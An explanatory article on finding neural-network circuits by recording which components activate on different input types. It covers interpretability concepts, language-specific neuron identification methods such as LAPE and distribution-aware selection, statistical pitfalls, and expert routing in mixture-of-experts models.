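# Finding neural circuits by recording which components activate on different inputs

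## Components, activations and circuits

Activation sampling is a way of studying how a neural network works. A researcher runs chosen inputs through the network, records which parts become active on each one, and compares the records for different kinds of input, such as French and English text, or images of dogs and images of cars. Parts that are active on one kind but not the other may be involved in how the network processes the first kind.

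Developers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects the next. A network may therefore translate or classify very well even though its developers cannot say which weights do what. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's usual process as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and then testing them. Activation sampling is mostly used to form the hypotheses.

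### From cat brains to artificial networks

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording the firing of cells in its primary visual cortex. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reports that one cell fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such a cell an edge detector, and call the images that excite it most its preferred stimuli. Researchers later recorded cells with far more complex preferred stimuli, including faces and one actress, Halle Berry.

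The same experiment is much easier on an artificial network, because a researcher can read every unit at once, repeat an input exactly, and change a unit's value at will. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early work done by hand, in which two groups in 2015 and 2016 inspected single neurons in text-processing networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of the current line. For image networks, it became common to run a large collection of pictures through the network and look at the nine that excite a unit most. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this evidence can be ambiguous. If a picture of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the unit could be responding to either the bird or the branch, and the top nine pictures may show only one of several kinds of image that it responds to.

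### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of units called neurons, and each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 has a sum of 5 on inputs 3 and 1, so it outputs 5. On inputs 1 and 3 its sum is −1, so it outputs 0. A neuron's output on a given input is called its activation.

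Convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, slide small grids of weights called filters across the picture. Applying one filter at every position produces a map of values called a channel. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied channels in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a family of them in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The photographs that activated a channel most strongly reliably showed curves at the expected angle, while those that activated it moderately tended to show less perfect curves or curves slightly off the angle.

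Transformers, the design behind current language models, need a few more terms. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This list is the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it assigns weights to the available positions, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. It expands the stream into a wider layer of neurons, applies a function such as ReLU, and maps the result back into the stream. If r₀ is the initial list for a token, the stream after layer k is, leaving out some rescaling steps,

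r_k = r₀ + (outputs of all attention layers up to k) + (outputs of all MLP blocks up to k).

Barez and colleagues explain that researchers can split a transformer's computation into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP blocks because the residual stream is a running sum. Some models replace the single MLP block in a layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

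All of these count as components, meaning parts whose activity a researcher can record, but some make better components than others. Inside an MLP block, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. No operation singles out the individual numbers of the residual stream in that way, and a concept may lie along any combination of them. Barez and colleagues say that the neurons, unlike the numbers in the stream, form a "privileged basis".

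### Components with several meanings

Many components are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle property, Olah and colleagues generated images that maximize the unit's output. The images showed whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing obvious in common. Attention heads can also be polysemantic.

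This is a serious problem for anyone who compares input types. A researcher who recorded 4e:55 only on cats and birds would take it for a cat unit and miss that it also responds to cars. It also makes the connections between units harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

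Their explanation is superposition, in which a network spreads one concept over many units that also serve other concepts. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a unit that responded specifically to cars, with windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spread the car signal across units that mostly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still recover which is present, and the network needs fewer units.

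Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. Its encoder converts an activation vector a into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder, a matrix D, rebuilds the original as a ≈ Dz. The standard training objective is to minimise

‖a − Dz‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|,

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second pushes most entries towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is a direction in the original layer's activations. That direction is an SAE feature, and zᵢ is its activation, which a researcher can record and compare across input types just like a neuron's.

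SAE features are often easier to name than neurons, but they only approximate the network's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A record of SAE features therefore omits information that the network uses. The features an SAE learns also depend on the text used to train it.

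### What counts as a circuit

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. Its nodes are neurons, or directions formed by combining neurons. Two nodes share an edge if they are in adjacent layers, and the edge has the same weight as their connection in the original network.

Each full curve detector in InceptionV1, for example, gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier, and the weights between an earlier and a later unit form a 5-by-5 grid. When the two units share an orientation, the strong positive weights trace the shape of the curve, and when their orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. The later unit in effect adds up short tangents along an arc and subtracts evidence for the opposite arc. The researchers then followed this description to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like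 the original. This is a demanding standard of evidence that is easier to meet in a small part of an image network than in a language model.

In current practice, the word "circuit" is used more loosely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the typical circuit in a language model, where the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks and the edges represent information passing between them through the residual stream. *Certified Circuits* (2026) lists other possible nodes, including channels and single MLP neurons. A transformer circuit can also link components in distant layers, because what one component adds to the residual stream remains available to all later components.

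A well-understood example of a circuit uses two kinds of attention head. Suppose a text contains the sequence A B C A B, and the model should continue it with C. A "previous-token head" in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, an "induction head" in a later layer finds the position with this information and attends to the C stored there. Barez and colleagues stress that the induction head could not do this without the earlier layer.

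The larger change is in how researchers draw a circuit's boundary. *MechRL* (2026) describes the usual workflow. The researcher picks a behaviour, builds a dataset that elicits it and chooses a score for how strongly the model shows it. The researcher then chooses a graph, such as one with a node for every head and MLP layer, and removes connections one at a time, keeping each removal only if the score holds up. The search can cover tens of thousands of connections, and those that remain form the circuit. The result therefore depends on the dataset and score as much as on the network. Several different subgraphs may pass the same tests, although papers commonly refer to "the" circuit for a task.

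To check the result, researchers run the circuit on its own. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a circuit C inside a network's graph G defines its own function, which is computed by running the components in C as usual and often holding everything else at constant values. Faithfulness is how closely this function's behaviour matches the full network's. The match is rarely perfect, and Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

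"Circuit finding" can refer to two different aims. Some researchers look for the components that carry out a capability, such as comparing two numbers, across a whole dataset. Others trace how features interact on one particular prompt. The results can differ, since a circuit that fits a dataset on average may fit individual examples poorly.

### Observing and intervening

Recording an activation does not change the network's computation. An intervention changes the activation partway through a run, and the rest of the network then uses the new value.

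Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher replaces a component's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and sees how the output changes. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt, saves a component's activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the second. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information that distinguishes the prompts. The comparison does not detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer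 is a city.

Recording activations can support causal claims about what makes a component active, but not about what its activity does to the rest of the network. Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves with varying angles, curvatures and backgrounds, and the curve detectors responded only near the expected orientation, which is good evidence that the orientation caused the response. Ordinary photographs or web text provide weaker evidence because many properties of the input vary at once. With either kind of input, the recording shows only that a component was active while the network produced its output, not that it helped to produce it.

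### The procedure

Put together, activation sampling runs as follows.

1. Choose the input types, and collect examples of each that differ as little as possible in other respects.
2. Run every example through the network with its weights unchanged.
3. Record the activation of each component on each example.
4. Compare the types, looking for selective components, whose activity differs strongly between them.
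5. Propose a set of components as the circuit for the behaviour in question.
6. Test the proposal by ablation or patching.

Much of the method's appeal is that it takes far less computation than ablation. A single run of the network records the activations of all its components, whereas ablation normally needs a separate run for each component. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 components, recording takes 1,000 runs, and ablating each component separately on each example takes ten million. Sharkey and colleagues think exhaustive intervention may take too much computation to be practical for large models, and researchers often use faster approximations. Sampling first reduces the number of candidates, so the slower test in step 6 only has to cover a short list. The risk is that a study stops at step 5, without running that test. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in the field have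 commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

### A network with four hidden units

A network small enough to compute by hand shows what a record of activations contains. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, as input and has one hidden layer of four ReLU neurons, h1 to h4. There are two input types with one example each, P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 1). The output is y = h1 − h2 + 2·h3, and the network classifies the input as P when y exceeds 2.

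| | Rule | On P = (1, 0) | On Q = (0, 1) | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(x1) | 1 | 0 | P only |
| h2 | ReLU(x2) | 0 | 1 | Q only |
| h3 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1 | 1 | both |
| h4 | ReLU(x1) | 1 | 0 | P only |
| Output y | h1 − h2 + 2·h3 | 3 | 1 | |
| Answer | "P" if y > 2 | "P" | not "P" | |

The output is 1 − 0 + 2 = 3 on P and 0 − 1 + 2 = 1 on Q, so the network answers both correctly. Someone who sampled its activations and counted a unit as active when its value was above zero would call h1 and h4 specific to P and h2 specific to Q. They would exclude h3 as unselective because its value is the same on both inputs. In step 5, they would then propose h1 and h4 as the circuit for the answer "P". These two units have identical records, and it is impossible to tell from those records whether either unit affects y.

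## Deciding when a component is active and for which inputs

In the four-unit network, a cut-off at zero excluded h3. A rule based on how much each unit adds to the output would have ranked h3 first, because its outgoing weight is twice as large as any other. Researchers who sample activations have to choose a rule before comparing input types, and different rules can produce very different lists of neurons from the same model.

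Much of the work on this question uses human languages as the input types, since text in many languages is easy to obtain and reliably label. Researchers look for language-specific neurons, which are active mainly on text in one language, such as French.

### Four meanings of "active"

The simplest rule is a cut-off at zero. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as active on a token if its activation is positive. This suits ReLU, because an inactive neuron then adds nothing to the residual stream. Llama and many other recent models use a smoother function, SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), whose output for a negative input is slightly below zero (SiLU(−1) is about −0.27). A neuron with a negative activation counts as inactive under this rule but still changes the residual stream, and its activation may differ between languages.

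In these models, either of two numbers could also serve as a neuron's activation. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream. It passes the first through SiLU to get the gate activation, a, and multiplies a by the second sum, u. The product a·u then goes back into the stream. Tang and colleagues record a. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares a with a·u in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The gate activation is positive about 25 per cent of the time, with large differences between languages, while the product is positive about 50 per cent of the time in every language. A cut-off at zero therefore distinguishes languages when applied to the gate activation but hardly at all when applied to the product, although it is the product that affects the rest of the network.

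A cut-off can also come from the data. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, object that a cut-off at zero ignores any information in negative activations. They count a neuron as active when its value exceeds the 90th percentile. Read literally, their formula calculates that percentile separately for each neuron in each language, which would make every neuron active about 10 per cent of the time in every language. The percentile can only distinguish languages if it is calculated from several languages' values pooled together.

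Rules also differ in how often a neuron must pass the cut-off. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) is mainly about forcing such neurons to higher values. Its baseline method selects a neuron for a language only if the neuron stays above zero throughout every sentence in that language. This gives a relatively large set that overlaps between languages, presumably because many neurons that are always on for French are always on for any text.

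The third option is to use the size of the activation. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) average a neuron's activation over all the tokens of a text, without a cut-off, and measure how well this average picks out French texts from texts in six languages. Their score, average precision, is 1 if every French text has a higher average than every text in another language. The earlier method they adapted took the maximum over tokens. A neuron that responds strongly to one word per text has a high maximum and an average close to zero, so the two versions can rank it very differently. Researchers who study image networks often use the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's mean activation on its preferred class with its mean on the other classes.

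A channel in an image network produces a map of values, which the researcher first has to reduce to one number. In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) tried four ways: the square root of the summed squares (the L2 norm), the sum of values above a threshold, the average and the maximum. Suppose one 10-by-10 map has a single value of 10 and zeros elsewhere, and another has the value 1 everywhere. The first has the larger maximum (10 against 1), the second has the larger average (1 against 0.1), and their L2 norms are equal. *ChannelExplorer* uses the thresholded sum by default because that measure showed the most channels with a consistent response to one class. This is reasonable for a display, but it would bias an estimate of how many channels are selective.

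They also use a relative definition, in which a channel is "fully activated" on an image if its activation ranks in a chosen top share of the layer's channels. Every image then has the same number of active channels, even if no channel responds strongly. A channel can also stop counting as active when its own value hasn't changed, because the values of other channels rose.

Finally, a researcher can measure a neuron's contribution, which is the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. That vector is a·u·w, where w is the list of weights through which the neuron writes to the stream. Some scores for mixture-of-experts models similarly multiply an expert's activity by the router's weight. In the four-unit network, the contributions to y on input P are 1 for h1, 2 for h3 and 0 for h4, which is active but has no connection to the output. Contribution comes closer than activation alone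 to measuring a neuron's causal effect, though in a deep network later layers may cancel or not use what the neuron adds.

### Language activation probability entropy

Tang and colleagues use the cut-off at zero in a method called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which many later studies have adopted. It works as follows for each neuron.

1. Run text in each language k through the model and estimate the activation probability p_k, the share of tokens on which the neuron is active.
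2. Divide each probability by their total, so that the results sum to 1: q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K).
3. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ q_k ln q_k. It is 0 if all the activity falls in one language and reaches its maximum, ln K, if the activity is equal in all K languages.
4. Discard the neuron if its activation probability is below a threshold in every language.
5. Keep the neurons with the lowest entropies, and assign each one to every language in which it passes the threshold.

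For example, a neuron might have activation probabilities of 0.60 in French, 0.03 in English and 0.03 in Japanese. Dividing each by their sum, 0.66, gives normalised values of 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045. The entropy is 0.087 + 0.141 + 0.141, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron with a probability of 0.30 in each language has an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10 nats. The table adds other cases, using the threshold of 0.515 that Tang and colleagues report for the largest model they tested.

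| French | English | Japanese | Entropy (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.37 | French neuron |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.10 | rejected |
| 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.37 | rejected as too weak |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.79 | French and English, if 0.79 is low enough |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | rejected, however much stronger it is in French |

The third row shows why the method needs step 4. Normalising removes information about how often the neuron is active overall, so a neuron that is almost always inactive can have the same entropy as one that activates mainly on French. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same reason for its filter. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model.

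The researchers ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through several models, including LLaMA-2 70B, which has 2.29 million neurons. Keeping the 1 per cent with the lowest entropy of activation probabilities across languages gave about 23,000 neurons, most of them in the first and last few layers. When the researchers set the neurons selected for Chinese to zero, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Zeroing random neurons only lowered it to 4.18. They also tried other definitions of "active" in a smaller LLaMA-2 model. When they used the entropy of mean activations instead of probabilities, zeroing one language's neurons also damaged other languages. Selecting every neuron active on more than 95 per cent of a language's tokens showed no clear pattern by language.

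Researchers largely decide how many neurons are on the final list. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) keeps between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons, depending on the experiment. The threshold also varies. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, uses 0.531 for one model and 0.554 for another. A count of a model's French neurons therefore means little without these settings.

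Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, compute the same entropy for SAE features. Zero is a more natural cut-off here because most features are at exactly zero on any given token, and the researchers changed the filters to suit this. In at least one language, a feature must be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of examples. Its activation probability in every other language must be below half its highest. Only 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B passed. These filters favour features that track the language of a whole text, so a feature for one French grammatical construction would fail even if it were specific to French.

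LAPE also depends on which languages the researcher includes, as both Tang and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues point out. Suppose a neuron has an activation probability of 0.60 in Hindi and 0.03 in both English and French. Its entropy is 0.37, so it looks like a Hindi neuron. If the researcher adds Marathi, which is written in the same script, and the neuron is active on 60 per cent of Marathi tokens too, the entropy rises to 0.88, although the neuron has not changed.

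### Information in low and negative activations

The last row of the table describes a neuron whose activation is always positive. Suppose its activation is around 10 on French and around 1 on the other languages. This neuron alone would be enough to identify French text, but LAPE rejects it because its activation probabilities are all 1, which gives an entropy of 1.10 nats.

LAPE also tends to reject neurons that are silent on one language and active on the rest. With seven languages, a neuron active on 3 per cent of English tokens and 60 per cent of tokens in each of the other six has an entropy of 1.82 nats, close to the maximum of 1.95, even though its silence identifies English as reliably as activity would.

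Kojima and colleagues selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision for a language and the 1,000 with the lowest, whose values tend to be low on that language and higher on others. To test both groups, they fixed the neurons at their typical values for the target language and let the model generate text without a prompt. In a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, fixing the top 1,000 raised the share of output in the target language from 12 to 55 per cent, averaged over six languages. Fixing the bottom 1,000 raised it to 60 per cent, and fixing both raised it to 93 per cent. In this model, the low values evidently carried about as much usable information as the high ones. In XGLM, a 564-million-parameter model from another family, fixing the top 1,000 alone worked much better, giving a share of 80 per cent compared with 38.5 per cent for the bottom 1,000.

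Mondal and colleagues raise a related problem, arguing that setting a neuron to zero does not truly switch it off. In Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, they changed the values of neurons chosen by their percentile method and measured exact-match scores on a question-answering test. The Vietnamese score stayed at 39 when those neurons were set to zero, but fell to 0 when they were set to their 10th percentile. Hindi and Chinese followed the same pattern. However, setting the neurons chosen by LAPE to zero cut the Vietnamese score from 39 to 13 and the Chinese score from 47 to 14. The effect of setting neurons to zero therefore depended on which method had selected them, and the two methods had chosen largely different neurons.

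### Comparing whole distributions

In September 2026, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* introduced Distribution-aware Language Neuron (DLN) selection, which compares the full range of a neuron's activations, including negative values, across languages. The method therefore needs no definition of "active".

For each pair of languages, it measures how far the two distributions overlap. If p(v) and q(v) are the probability densities of the activation v in the two languages, the overlap coefficient is

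S = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv.

S is the area that lies under both curves. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For the neuron whose activation is around 10 on French and around 1 on English, S is close to 0. For two bell curves of equal width, S is 0.40 when their means are about 1.7 standard deviations apart. The researchers estimate each density with a histogram of 400 bins.

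The method then tries every way of splitting the languages into two groups and chooses the split that minimizes the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. Suppose the overlaps are 0.2 for French and English, 0.3 for French and Japanese, and 0.9 for English and Japanese. Separating French from the other two gives a largest overlap of 0.3, while either other split gives 0.9, so French forms its own group. The method selects the neuron if this largest overlap is no higher than a threshold, and assigns it to the languages in the smaller group. The threshold is the lowest 1 per cent of overlaps across the model, about 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the neuron in the example would count as French. A neuron whose smaller group contains several languages counts as multi-language.

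The researchers tested DLN selection and LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B with seven languages, using 100,000 Wikipedia tokens per language to select neurons. They then mean-patched the selected neurons, replacing each one's activation on held-out text with its average over the other languages. The damage is the resulting increase in the model's loss, in nats per token. The table shows the results on Wikipedia for single-language neurons. Its last column shows the results when the DLN neurons were set to zero instead.

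| Language | LAPE neurons | Damage, LAPE | DLN neurons | Damage, DLN | Damage, DLN, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 188 | 1.466 | 0.011 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| French | 822 | 0.141 | 780 | 1.208 | 0.297 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 616 | 1.843 | 0.165 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 199 | 1.662 | 0.881 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.605 | 0.419 |
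| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 247 | 1.596 | 0.834 |

Averaged over the seven languages, DLN's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to their own language as LAPE's, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES, a collection of translated sentences. Part of this difference comes from DLN's smaller groups of neurons. DLN's total damage averaged 1.20 nats, about twice LAPE's 0.57, but LAPE's Japanese neurons did more total damage than DLN's.

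The difference is largest for English. Patching LAPE's 61 English neurons did no measurable damage, and neither did patching those chosen by a recent variant of LAPE. Patching the 188 DLN neurons raised the English loss by 1.47 nats, which means the model's probability for the correct next token typically fell to less than a quarter of its former value. About 70 per cent of these DLN neurons have a negative average on English text, while the group's average on other languages is clearly positive. LAPE tends to reject neurons like these, which mostly become less active on English.

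Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages, and speculated that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer neurons for it. The DLN results suggest that the definition of "active" accounts for part of this gap, but not all of it, since DLN selection also finds far fewer neurons for English than for French, Spanish or Indonesian.

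Chinese was the exception, with only 27 single-language neurons. The method assigned 93 per cent of Chinese neurons to groups shared with other languages, most often with Japanese alone. Patching the 232 neurons in the Chinese-Japanese group raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Tang and colleagues had found a similar overlap in LLaMA-2, where about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

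Mean-patching moves DLN neurons a long way because they are selected for having well-separated distributions, but that distance alone does not explain the damage. When the researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, the average damage was 0.013 nats, about 1 per cent of the damage from patching the DLN neurons. The choice of intervention still matters. Setting the neurons to zero, as earlier studies of LAPE did, reduces DLN's advantage per neuron to about 2.4 times, going by the paper's figures for each language, and makes its total damage slightly lower than LAPE's. For English, the damage from zeroing DLN neurons almost vanishes, since zero is an ordinary value for them on English text.

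The paper states three limits. It covers only seven languages, and it tests only models with the gated design and SiLU, so the method might work differently in models with ordinary MLP blocks. Patching the product a·u also has a weaker effect than patching a, because the averages for different languages are about four times closer together for the product. DLN selection still finds useful neurons from the product and keeps most of its selectivity, while LAPE loses about three quarters or more of its own.

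### Sampling error

An activation probability is an estimate from a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different number. If n observations are independent, the standard error of an estimated probability p is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.30, the standard error is 0.046 with 100 observations and 0.0014 with 100,000. About 95 per cent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value.

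But tokens from the same document are not independent. A neuron that responds to football may be active throughout a match report and inactive for the next hundred articles, so later tokens in the report add little information to the earlier ones. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation in the neuron's activity (active or not) between two tokens of the same document. Suppose the 100,000 tokens come from 200 documents of 500 tokens each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is then 50.9, so the sample gives only as much information as about 1,960 independent tokens, and the standard error is 0.010 instead of 0.0014.

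Researchers rarely know ρ, and it differs from neuron to neuron. They can avoid the problem by repeatedly drawing whole documents at random from the sample, with replacement, and recomputing the probability each time. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. They can also reduce each text to one number, as Kojima and colleagues do with their 500 texts per language, and treat the text as the unit of observation.

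The same mistake can occur in later tests. The DLN paper also measured whether patching changed the number of questions the model answered correctly, and tested the results for statistical significance. The tests for damage to other languages reused the same questions for each set of patched neurons. The paper warns that the results are therefore not independent and that the significance test probably overstates how significant the small changes are.

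### Screening many neurons

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons in its MLP blocks, so some will look selective by chance. Suppose every neuron is active on 30 per cent of texts in every language, and a researcher samples 20 independent French texts. Each neuron has about a 0.026 per cent chance of being active on 14 or more of them, so about 120 neurons would have an estimated probability of 0.70 or higher of being active on French text. A researcher who looked only at the top of the list would think these neurons were selective for French, although none of them is.

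Larger samples mostly remove this danger for strong effects. With a standard error of 0.01, the most extreme of the 458,752 estimates would be around 0.35, far short of the contrast between 0.60 and 0.03 in the earlier example. Chance remains a problem for weaker differences and for studies with few examples per input type.

Ranking methods always return a list, so LAPE with a 1 per cent cut-off selects thousands of neurons even if no neuron distinguishes the languages. A simple check is to shuffle the documents' language labels and run the method again. If the lowest entropies are about as low as before, the original ranking was mostly noise.

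The estimated probabilities of the top-ranked neurons also overstate the difference between languages, because these neurons rank highly partly because they are selective and partly because sampling error raised their scores. To correct for this, neurons should be chosen on one set of documents and measured on another. Splitting each article between the two sets is not enough, because its halves share a topic and vocabulary. The DLN study evaluated its neurons on Wikipedia text it had not used for selection and on FLORES. FLORES is the stronger check because a pattern peculiar to encyclopaedia articles would probably weaken on a different kind of text.

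### Input types that differ in more than one way

Held-out text does not reveal a bias that it shares with the original sample. Suppose 60 per cent of the tokens in a French sample come from articles about football, and 10 per cent of those in an English sample do. A neuron is active on half of all football tokens and on 2 per cent of other tokens, whatever the language. Its activation probability is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.308 in French and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068 in English, so it looks more than four times as active in French. A second sample with the same mixture of topics would show the same difference, and a larger one would make it seem more certain that the neuron responds to French, when it actually responds to football.

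Comparing Wikipedia text across languages can confuse language with topic, because each edition covers a different mix of subjects. Translations keep the topic the same, and both Kojima and colleagues and Andrylie and colleagues select their neurons or features partly from FLORES, a dataset of translated sentences. But translated text can differ from native text, for example by following the wording of the original, so a result is more convincing if it holds for both. Another approach is to vary language and topic separately, using French and English texts about football and about cooking. A language neuron should distinguish French from English within each topic.

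Script is harder to separate from language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues in its title that such models mainly represent the writing system. If so, some neurons that researchers attribute to a language may respond to its characters. The overlap between Chinese and Japanese fits this reading, and Tang and colleagues suggest shared characters as the cause. Comparing Hindi with Urdu and Marathi could help to test this, because Hindi is closely related to Urdu in speech but shares its script with Marathi, a different language. A neuron active on Hindi and Marathi but not on Urdu probably responds to the script.

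Tokenization can mislead in a similar way. Text in languages that were rare in the training data is often split into shorter tokens, sometimes single characters or bytes. A neuron that helps reassemble these tokens would be active on much of the text in those languages and on little English text, so its activation probabilities would look like those of a language neuron.

Even a well-matched comparison does not show which property of the inputs activates a component. Activation probabilities showed that the English features selected by Andrylie and colleagues were active mainly on English. A language model then described the features from examples of text on which they were active. It described one as conversation, with filler words and idioms, and another as formal writing, with numbers, dates and names. But both features had to be active in at least 98 per cent of the English examples to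 qualify, so neither can respond only to one style. The descriptions may reflect the particular examples that the language model was given.

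## Experts in mixture-of-experts models

A neuron outputs a number on every token, so a researcher has to decide which numbers count as active. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router selects which experts run on each token, so a researcher can record which experts were active without making that decision. Researchers disagree about what these records show.

### How the router works

In a layer with E experts, the router is a matrix W with one row per expert. For a token whose residual stream is the vector x, the layer works as follows.

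1. Multiply W by x to get one score per expert, h_i.
2. Convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function: g_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j).
3. Select the k experts with the highest probabilities. Call this set T.
4. Run only those experts, and add up their outputs weighted by their probabilities:

y = Σ_{i ∈ T} g_i · E_i(x).

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the output is 0.64·E₁(x) + 0.24·E₂(x). Some models rescale the selected weights to sum to 1, and some add a shared expert that runs on every token.

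OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer, according to *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32, and Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B selects 2 of 8.

The routing record gives unusually strong evidence that an expert was not involved. An unselected expert adds exactly zero, so removing it would not change the layer's output for that token, whereas removing a neuron with a low activation might. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, point out that developers could remove an expert that is never used on a domain without affecting performance there. The record is weaker evidence that a selected expert affected the model's output, because the expert may have a tiny weight or later layers may not use what it adds. Selection is also relative,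 since the router picks k experts for every token however well they suit it, and the expert ranked just below the cut-off may have missed it narrowly.

Training tends to send almost all tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. To prevent this, developers usually add a load-balancing term to the training loss, which penalises uneven use. If each token goes to k of E experts and the balance is perfect, each expert processes k/E of all tokens, which is 12.5 per cent in both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. This limits how specialised an expert can be. An expert that handled only a domain making up 2 per cent of the training text would fall far short of its share. Muennighoff and colleagues used load balancing in OLMoE, but suspect that it may explain why earlier studies found little specialisation.

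### Domains or tokens

Much of the original evidence dates from 2024, when the developers of several open models published routing records. The Mixtral team compared routing across different parts of the Pile, a text collection that includes scientific papers, legal documents, code and web pages. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that the team saw little variation between the parts and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

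Muennighoff and colleagues reached a different conclusion for OLMoE. They measured the share of each domain's tokens that the router sent to each expert. With even routing, each expert would receive 12.5 per cent. One expert in the first layer received nearly all tokens from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers, and many other experts received well above or below 12.5 per cent of the tokens from particular domains. The shares were much more even on general web text.

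On the same measure, Mixtral's experts stayed close to the even share of 25 per cent in every layer and domain, so the disagreement was partly a real difference between models. OLMoE's experts were trained from scratch, but the researchers believe Mixtral's eight experts all started from one ordinary model, and they suspect this caused the difference.

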